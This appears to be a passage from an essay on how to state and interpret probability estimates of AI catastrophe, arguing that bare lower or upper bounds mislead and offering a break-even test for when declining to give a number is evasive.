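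A lower bound can also mislead, even if it is true. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky gave "at least 10%" as the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Hubinger's 2026 estimate of extinction was above 10%, and readers can't tell whether he meant 11% or 60%. Lower bounds are tempting because they are easier to defend than a best guess and are often high enough to justify what the speaker wants. But people remember the number and forget the "at least". If three researchers who privately believe 12%, 30% and 60% all say "at least 10%", the public will conclude that experts agree on about 10%, even though their average is 34%.

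A sceptic may say "less than 5%" and mean one in a million. Anyone who gives only an upper or lower bound should add a best guess or the other end of the range. A lower bound alone is still enough to justify a precaution if it is above the probability at which the precaution breaks even. "At least 10%" is enough for a precaution that breaks even at 0.1%, but not for one that breaks even at 20%.

### A test for evasion

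Someone has a good reason to withhold a number if they would recommend the same thing whether the risk were at the bottom or the top of the range they consider reasonable, because they don't need a number for that decision. If their recommendation would change, it depends on an estimate, and they should say roughly what that estimate is.

Cowen says that AI catastrophe is a distant possibility and that people should take the plunge. If he would give the same advice whether the risk was 0.1% or 30%, because he thinks slowing down can't reduce it, he can defend that claim instead of giving a number. But if he would hesitate at 30%, his advice depends on the risk being lower, and saying "nobody can foresee those futures" evades the question of how large it is.

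Cowen attributes to his critics the argument that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. For an actual plane, the critics don't need to estimate the risk. Most people would stay at home whether the chance of a crash was 0.1% or 30%, because missing a flight is a small loss. Halting AI would be a much larger loss. If a halt cost $5 trillion and halved the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it would break even at a risk of 10%, so a critic who demands a halt has to argue that the risk is at least that high or that the loss would be greater. If the loss were valued at a hundred times as much, a risk of 0.1% would be enough, but not knowing whether the plane can land doesn't show that the risk is even that high.
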